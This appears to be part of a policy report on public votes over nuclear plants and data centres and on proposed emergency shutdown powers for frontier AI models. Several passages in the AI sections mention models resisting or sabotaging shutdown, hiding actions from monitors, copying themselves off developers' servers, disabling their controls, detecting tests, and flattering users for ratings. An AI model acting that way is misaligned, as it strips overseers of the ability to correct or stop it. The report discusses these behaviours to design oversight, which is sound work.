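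To get a hearing today, petitioners must submit a "contention", a specific objection to the application. They normally have 60 days to say what is wrong or missing, explain why it matters to the licence, and support the point with facts or expert opinion. An objection that nuclear power is dangerous would fail, but one that the company has underestimated floods at the site might succeed if a hydrologist backs it. The hearing covers only the contentions that the board has admitted. Everyone else can send comments, attend public meetings or make a short statement at the hearing, according to a 2013 NRC memo.

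A board usually has one lawyer and two technical experts, all from the NRC's own panel. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and then to a federal court.

### How often objectors win

Objectors rarely win outright. In January 1984 a board refused to license Byron, a nearly finished plant in Illinois, because it did not trust the owner's checks on its contractors' work. An appeal panel ordered more hearings, the owner produced more evidence, and the board approved the plant later that year. Objectors did better in 2012 with a legal objection that engineering could not fix. A board ruled that a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland could not be licensed because a French company owned all of the business applying for the licence.

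Counting objectors' victories understates what hearings achieve, since a company may correct its application to avoid losing. But objectors pay for their own lawyers and experts, and the people judging the case work for the agency whose staff have usually already recommended the licence. The right to a hearing is most useful for exposing a specific mistake, and it does not let residents refuse a reactor that meets the rules.

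Reforms have made hearings simpler and faster. In 2004 the NRC dropped trial-style procedure in most cases, so board members, rather than the parties' lawyers, now ask most of the questions. Objectors sued. The NRC argued that section 189a does not require a trial-type hearing, and the court let the new rules stand. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC 25 months to decide on certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites, including the time for hearings. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings. None of these changes repealed the right to a hearing, but a residents' group already struggles to find a hydrologist in the 60 days it has, and a tighter schedule for the whole case favours the side that already has staff to work on it.

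### Zwentendorf

Austria's only nuclear power station is at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. The plant was finished and had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a national vote on it, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether a bill that parliament had passed in July, on the peaceful use of nuclear energy and the opening of Zwentendorf, should become law. The count announced that evening was 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favour, or 50.47 to 49.53 per cent, according to *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website. Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* gives slightly different totals, with a margin of 30,068 votes, and lists 75,996 invalid ballots. Turnout was 64 per cent, according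 to the House of Austrian History.

The vote bound parliament, because a bill that loses such a referendum cannot become law. In December parliament also prohibited nuclear power in Austria. It could have repealed that ban later, and the House of Austrian History notes that Kreisky and the next government looked into opening the plant. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended those plans, though the owners had already agreed to liquidate the company. *After the referendum*, on the same website, puts the total cost of the plant, including maintenance and liquidation, at 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion. Publicly owned electricity companies paid most of it, so the cost fell largely on the Austrian public.

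PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for a yes vote was the waste of money. That is really an argument for voting earlier, since the same question in 1971, before construction, would have cost almost nothing. A more awkward problem is that Kreisky had hinted he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who had no objection to the reactor probably voted no to be rid of him, and with a margin of less than one percentage point, they may have decided the result. (Kreisky stayed on, and won the next election comfortably.)

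### Rancho Seco

Sacramento's voters knew far more about their reactor, Rancho Seco, which had been producing electricity unreliably since 1975. An accident in December 1985 put it out of action for more than two years, while customers' bills rose. In June 1988 voters narrowly rejected immediate closure. The plant kept breaking down, and in a second vote on 6 June 1989 about 53 per cent voted against keeping it in operation. The board of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which owned the plant, had promised to respect the result, and the shutdown began the next day.

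The NRC had not ordered the closure, and nobody had to prove that the plant was unsafe. Federal law bars states and cities from closing a reactor on grounds of radiation safety, which the NRC regulates. Sacramento could close the plant because the public owns the utility and its customers elect the board, so they were deciding what to do with their own property. They also paid to dismantle the plant, which took until 2009 and cost roughly $500 million, although some of that would have been spent eventually anyway. The utility also had to find other sources of electricity.

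Voters have sometimes chosen to keep nuclear plants open. Maine voters did so three times in the 1980s, and in 1988 Massachusetts voters rejected, by about two to one, a measure to close two plants.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 there were 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes. CNBC described all of them as restrictions, which is not quite right. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's tracker, finds that a yes vote would have restricted data centres in 28 cases and allowed or supported them in 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. (Other trackers draw the boundary differently. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, uses a count of 45.)

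The measures differed greatly in legal force. This breakdown follows Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an analysis from the election reference site Ballotpedia:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban most data centres, or only large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
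| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning where there was none | 2 | Approved |
| Demand financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Require a review before the city approves large projects | 1 | Rejected |
| Rezone land or allow data centres on it | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
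| Advise officials, without binding them | 9 | Two against data centres approved, seven in favour rejected |

Most of these votes began with citizens' petitions, which accounted for 31 of the 38 measures counted by September in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026).

Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water a day. This looks like L4 on the Democracy Levels scale, because a project that exceeds any of these limits automatically goes to a binding vote, without residents having to collect signatures each time.

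Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worried about electricity and water use, noise, land and pressure on the local grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger about utility costs and pollution. These are reporters' summaries rather than exit polls, but the concerns they describe are much like complaints about a quarry or a motorway, and hardly involve what the AI models inside the buildings might do.

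### Harwood

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital is building a data centre. Residents voted 325 to 105 against the measure on their ballot, according to Ballotpedia results cited in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

Despite that headline, Harwood's vote was on a proposed amendment to the town's charter, not on whether to have a data centre. The amendment would have applied to future large projects of any kind, but not to Applied Digital's. Before approving a project, the town would have needed an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings based on "substantial" evidence. In September, KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026) presented it as a transparency measure.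 The amendment that voters rejected was therefore closer to the NRC's hearings than to Ohio's bans.

The amendment's supporters had a real grievance about how late the project was disclosed. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. The company says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the new procedure would be too expensive for such a small town and would burden other businesses. The cost objection is fair, since a few hundred households would be paying for the experts. Supporters put much of the blame for their defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge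 narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

*Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that another town backed a data centre a month later. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a project already under construction. They too were not deciding whether to have the data centre. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) points out that the vote concerned only the financing.

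### Getting a vote, and making it count

Officials and developers can resist public votes on data centres, as they did in Trenton, Ohio. In July, residents submitted 336 valid signatures for a charter amendment banning data centres. The council demanded 820, a tenth of all registered voters. In September the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state constitution required only 128, a tenth of the people who had voted in the last city election, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026). A company building a data centre in the city had joined the case on the council's side.

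About 80 per cent of voters then backed a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. Nine days later the developer, Prologis, sued. Its project would use 250 megawatts, and the city had approved it before the vote (Giella (2026), *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Prologis argues that a developer with valid permits who has already spent heavily has a "vested" right to finish. Construction continued in the meantime (Knobel (2026), *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). Residents asked the court to let them defend the ban themselves, because they believe that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley (2026), *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban*). Their suspicion is understandable given the council's behaviour in August.

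Zwentendorf was also finished and permitted, but Austrians could still reject it, largely because public companies owned it and the public absorbed the loss. If Trenton's voters can cancel a private project at this stage, someone has to decide whether the city owes Prologis compensation. With 8,000 voters, the city could not easily pay for a building of nearly a million square feet.

Elsewhere, courts blocked votes that opponents of data centres had sought. In Frederick County, Maryland, officials accepted 21,029 signatures against a data centre zone (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*), but a judge ruled that the county's charter does not allow a referendum on this kind of ordinance (Law360, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). In Wilmington, Ohio, the state's supreme court kept an initiative off the ballot because it would have let private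 citizens sue data centres for breaking zoning rules (Court News Ohio, *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot*, 2026). Wilmington's voters could still reject four rezonings in November.

### What a vote on a building can control

A reactor endangers the area around it, so voters who reject one keep the hazard out of that area. The NRC's 50-mile presumption is therefore a sensible first guess at who should have a say. A data centre also has local effects, and a vote can keep its noise, generators and water use out of a town.

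The risks of an AI model do not depend on where its computers are. If Trenton's ban holds, people there can still use ChatGPT, someone in another country can still use it to attack Trenton's hospital, and the company can train the same model in Texas. No ballot measure of this kind changes the rules a chatbot follows, the tests it must pass before release or the conditions under which it must be withdrawn. Residents who approve a data centre gain no say over these either, and the data centre's landlord may not know which models its tenant runs.

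Enough local refusals could still slow AI development overall by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. This would be a crude control, because a shortage affects a model for finding new medicines as much as one for writing malware, and the largest companies can best afford higher prices. Slowing development this way would also take many more refusals. No state has held a statewide vote, and a proposed Ohio amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts did not get the required 413,487 signatures by its July deadline, according to Montminy.

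Developers can also avoid a size limit by splitting a project into smaller buildings. Ten 25-megawatt buildings would use as much power as Prologis's project, but none would exceed Trenton's limit. A measure going to voters in Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December addresses this by adding up the demand of several data centres.

### Consent and the local veto

The best argument for direct votes is that a large project should need the consent of the people who will live beside it. Elected councils are supposed to give that consent for them, but Harwood's mayor had promised the developer confidentiality before residents knew there was anything to discuss, and Trenton's council tried to keep the question off the ballot. A vote can also bind future councils. Governing quotes a supporter of the ban that Monterey Park, California, adopted in June as saying that future councils cannot overturn it,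 even if developers pay for friendly candidates. This is an advantage for residents who distrust the council, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct.

One objection to local votes is that a town can block computing power or electricity that would mostly benefit people elsewhere, who have no vote. The town also gives up tax revenue, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Governing that Monterey Park's ban signals that the area is "closed for business". But the developer there had already withdrawn in March, and a town may knowingly give up revenue for the sake of quiet. The objection is stronger for nuclear power, because each large plant that a district refuses is a serious loss to the grid.

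Refusing a project may also just move the burden. After the vote on Zwentendorf, Austrian utilities built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr, so the neighbourhood avoided a small risk of a terrible accident but was certain to get air pollution. In August 2025 Tucson's council rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer went ahead on the same site under the county's jurisdiction. The refusal did achieve something, because the developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. It is too early to say where projects will go after the bans of November 2026, but towns with few organised residents are the most likely places.

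Electricity bills are the clearest example of the limits of a local vote. Ohio belongs to a power market that covers all or part of 13 states. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26 to data centres, and customers across the region share such costs. Residents of Trenton could therefore vote down a data centre and still pay more because of one in Virginia. Only state or federal regulators can decide how to divide these costs.

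## Proposed permits and emergency stops for frontier AI

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from training a frontier model until they had a way to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later his administration recommended giving state officials the power to order a shutdown. By then, members of Congress had drafted several proposals to create the same power at the federal level. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

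### The bill Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have covered some models that another company had trained further, if that work cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model.

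The developer would have decided when to use the switch. The state's main power would have been to sue. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction, and for a penalty if a violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The first penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones 30 per cent. If that computing had cost $200 million, the first penalty could have been $20 million, twenty times the maximum under SB 53. Drafts from the California Legislature show that developers would also have needed an outside audit every year, and that the attorney general could have read the unredacted report.

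A judge would therefore examine the evidence before the state stopped anything. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, which is fast enough for most dangers but not for an attack already under way.

TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that industry opponents called the bill technically infeasible and a threat to innovation. Newsom objected that it judged models by size and cost, not by how people used them, so a small specialised model could be just as dangerous and fall outside the law. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it is a reason to cover more models, not to leave the largest ones without an off switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom revived the idea himself in September 2026.

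### California's new recommendations

In its executive order of that month, California asked whether developers should have to build a "kill switch" and have an independent verification organisation continually check that it works. The state's Government Operations Agency responded on 18 November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. Developers would need verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

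The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This power would be unusual because officials could limit how a company does research as well as what it releases.

The shutdown power is a last resort. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Letting the company act first makes sense because it knows its system best and can usually act faster than an agency. But a company rarely refuses outright. It is more likely to take a small step and claim that it is enough, so a statute would have to specify who decides whether it is.

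No one has settled what counts as an emergency either. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026), a commentary for risk managers, objects that the word requires judgement and does not specify what evidence would be enough. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a list of known dangers would leave out unforeseen ones. The law could still give examples, such as a model that attacks outside computers or one that its developer can no longer switch off.

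An immediate order takes effect before a court has reviewed it. California already accepts this for robotaxis, as it did with Cruise. But if the order is wrong, a later judgment cannot restore the days that the company and its customers lost.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. In the same week as the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under existing law over cyberattacks by its agents.

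### How to stop a model

Most people use frontier models over the internet. The operator, which is either the developer or a partner cloud company, keeps copies of the model on servers in several data centres. When someone types a question, software sends it to one of those copies, which sends back a reply. The operator controls every step, so it has several ways to intervene.

The mildest emergency measure is to block the accounts causing trouble. This takes minutes and doesn't affect other users, but an attacker can open new accounts. The operator can also disable one ability (such as running code or browsing the web), send all requests to an older model, or stop the model from answering anyone. If the developer will not do any of this, whoever hosts the model can disconnect the machines, provided the law allows or requires it.

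A containment protocol that includes all these steps is better than a single switch. A faulty filter or a few hostile users do not justify shutting down a service that millions of people use, and officials with only one drastic option may hesitate to use it. The controls must also be outside anything the model can change, because an agent with access to the company's systems could otherwise disable them.

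Even a complete shutdown does not undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has copied a program onto somebody else's server, that program can keep running after the model stops. The server's owner has to find it, and the agent's records may help, which is one reason to preserve them.

None of these steps works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and even a very large model is easy to store. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, and each takes up one byte. The whole file is about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A single server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has just enough memory to run it:

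8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

Cloud companies can refuse to host a model, but an unknown number of copies may exist on private servers. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This was realistic, but it left the public unprotected once a dangerous model had spread beyond that control.

### An invented emergency, hour by hour

Suppose California has adopted the recommendations, and a developer in San Francisco runs a popular model that writes and executes code. An auditor finds that a series of requests makes the model carry out a complete attack on a hospital's network. Nobody is known to have used the method for a real attack.

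| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor reports the method to the developer |
| 3 | The developer reproduces it, adds a filter and blocks 40 suspicious accounts |
| 9 | The auditor gets round the filter and asks the developer to stop the model from executing code. The developer refuses, because it expects a better filter in two days |
| 10 | The auditor alerts the state |
| 15 | State officials confirm the method on a test network and make the same request. The developer refuses again |
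| 17 | The state orders a shutdown |
| 18 | The developer sends its users to an older model |
| 21 | Cloud companies finish switching off their copies |
| 26 | The developer asks a judge to suspend the order, and the model stays off in the meantime |
| 48 | The developer's incident report is due |

California's report would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That is a big improvement, but here the deadline falls 31 hours after the order. The state could act in time only because the auditor spoke up, so auditors need a clear right to go to the authorities without the client's permission. (A dangerous method that nobody has used might not count as an incident at all, in which case the developer would have nothing to report.)

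If a member of the public had found the method instead, she could have reported it to the state under SB 53, but she would have no right to an answer unless the legislature created that right.

The shutdown at hour 17 also goes further than necessary. At hour 9 the auditor had asked the developer to disable one ability, which would have removed the danger while letting people keep using the model for letters and homework. A good statute would let officials order that step first and require them to explain why it was not enough before ordering anything stricter.

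By hour 18 the model's users also have a problem. The hospital that the order protects may use the model to summarise patients' records. An older model can take over, but staff have not checked it for this work, and software written for the new model may fail with the old one. Legion, the legal software company, was in a similar position during the June suspension. A business can prepare by testing a second supplier, but a blind person who relies on a model to describe what is in front of her may not have another option.

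The order also has a geographical limit. The developer might argue that California can protect only Californians, and might block users there while continuing to serve everyone else. An attacker in another state could then still use the model against a hospital in Los Angeles. California has a better claim to order a full shutdown if the developer controls the model from San Francisco, but a court would have to decide. This limit is a strong reason to prefer a federal power.

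### Two federal shutdown bills

Two such bills reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members. The table compares them with SB 1047. Its sources are the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and, for the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary.

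| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over $100 million of computing, and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology | Over 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Breach of the law | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
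| Proof | Evidence that persuades the judge | The secretary's determination | Written finding, with the burden on the government |
| Duration | As the judge orders | No limit stated | 45 days provisionally, 90 days for a final order, renewable on a new finding |
| Challenge | Ordinary appeal | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Expedited hearing |
| Public's part | None in the decision | Users receive notice of an order | Anyone may report an incident |

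In the hypothetical emergency, the homeland security secretary could probably do nothing at hour 17, because Lieu's bill requires an incident to have already happened. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Other kinds count even if they cause no damage, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The model in the example is only following its users' requests, and nobody has been hurt so far.

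The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act only on a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of property damage. SB 53 uses the same thresholds, but the FRONTIER Act also requires the risk to be present or impending. An attack that shut down a large hospital's intensive care might qualify, but the secretary would have to leave an attack on a small clinic to the developer.

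That difference between the bills also matters for open-weight models. A power that applies only after an incident cannot stop people from downloading the weights beforehand, whereas the commerce secretary could block a release based on risk alone.

Lieu's bill also defines "loss of control" too broadly. The term covers any case in which a model pursues an unintended goal outside testing, even if the goal is not dangerous. A customer service agent that flatters people to get better ratings might count. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a company's main model over flattery, but that requirement leaves much to the secretary's judgment.

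The bill may not cover the kind of accident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in in support of the bill, and that break-in began as a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ends when the model escapes. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would use that gap. An added sentence about escapes would close it.

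Lieu's bill is more detailed about how to carry out an order. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider gradual steps, such as slowing a model or moving to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then check its compliance, at the company's premises if necessary, and could demand documents and testimony.

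The company gets little protection. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. To challenge the order in court, the company must itself sue in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, which has no expiry date.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must prove its case for a shutdown order and lift the order once the risk has passed. If a final order follows a provisional one, a model could still be off for 135 days before the secretary must make a new finding. At the pace of AI development in 2026, that is long enough for competitors to overtake it, so the expedited hearing protects a company more than the expiry date does.

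Defying an order under Lieu's bill could cost a company $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is lower, at $10 million a day for each violation, but wilful violations are crimes. An executive who isn't deterred by the fine would probably take the risk of prison more seriously.

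Neither bill lets a resident demand an order or challenge a decision not to issue one, but the FRONTIER Act opens its confidential reporting system to the public. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but it exempts companies' non-public information from federal, state and local disclosure laws.

On 19 November Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI also describes an updated FRONTIER Act that would add penalties for near misses and set a federal minimum for state laws. The July version of that act would have overridden state laws, including SB 53, on transparency, audits and incident reports. A minimum would be better for California, which wants stricter rules on all three.

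### A permit or a ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. After the pause, developers of the most advanced systems would in effect need a permit, whereas an emergency order leaves developers free to release a model until somebody intervenes.

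The difficulty with the ban is its definition of superintelligence, which would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict official could apply this definition to models that companies already sell, which write software, prove theorems and draft contracts as well as trained people do. Ordinary users might then lose tools they rely on, which most supporters of a ban on superintelligence probably don't intend.

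Other parts of the definition address the danger more directly. They cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity and, according to Common Dreams, systems capable of subverting shutdown commands. A regulator could test for resistance to shutdown, at least roughly, by giving a model a task and then trying to interrupt it. A model that detects the test might allow the interruption for that reason, so passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

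A ban also works better than an emergency order against a model that nobody could stop. If a system could copy itself off its developer's servers, an order at hour 17 might be useless. The argument for acting before training is therefore strongest for the systems that Sanders and Casar most fear, and much weaker for a typical new chatbot.

The largest companies accept some federal oversight. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release. A company could launch despite a damning report. Anthropic went further the same month, accepting that a statute should let the government block unsafe deployments. This concession is more useful, because an evaluator without the power to block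 a release can only give advice.

### Objections

An order to shut down a chatbot also stops much lawful speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors could hold back a film only briefly, and only if they went promptly to court and carried the burden of proof. If a court treated a shutdown as censorship, the FRONTIER Act would be more likely to survive than Lieu's bill, because its orders expire and the government has to prove its case. Turning off only the dangerous ability would further reduce the free-speech problem.

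*Political abuse.* A president could use the power to punish a company or silence a chatbot that gives unwelcome answers. The risk is serious because both federal bills give the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. But the June suspension showed that officials can already take a model offline. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers have to expect suspensions with little warning. A statute could therefore limit the executive's power as well as add to it. The Canary Institute reads the FRONTIER Act as barring any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk except under the Act. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as export control, unless Congress explicitly ruled that out.

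Regulatory capture is a risk because the agency may come to depend on the companies it supervises. The Canary Institute notes that the FRONTIER Act would put oversight under an official whom the commerce secretary appoints without Senate confirmation, with no money set aside and no power to demand documents. Outside verification organisations would have to refer emergencies to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But only about five developers are large enough to need such an organisation, and the organisations want repeat business. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. California's advisers suggest that the state license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

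President Trump has cited China in defending his hands-off policy, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026). If American companies have to stop and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead, and its users might move to Chinese models that no American official can switch off. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country. Sanders and Casar would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but their pause would begin without waiting for one. The objection is much weaker against stopping one model for a few days to deal with a specific fault, particularly if the fault would let foreign spies use the model against American hospitals.

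### What surveys show

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent chose the alternative, which was to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of that year. Sixty-four per cent thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it has been shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and the 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept a system shown to be safe and controllable.

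Both polls found support for the general aim of these bills, but neither included a question about an order to switch off a model already in use. Gallup's question also combined safety with data security, which many people may care about more. A better question would specify which official gives the order, how long it lasts, and that it might apply to a model respondents use at work.
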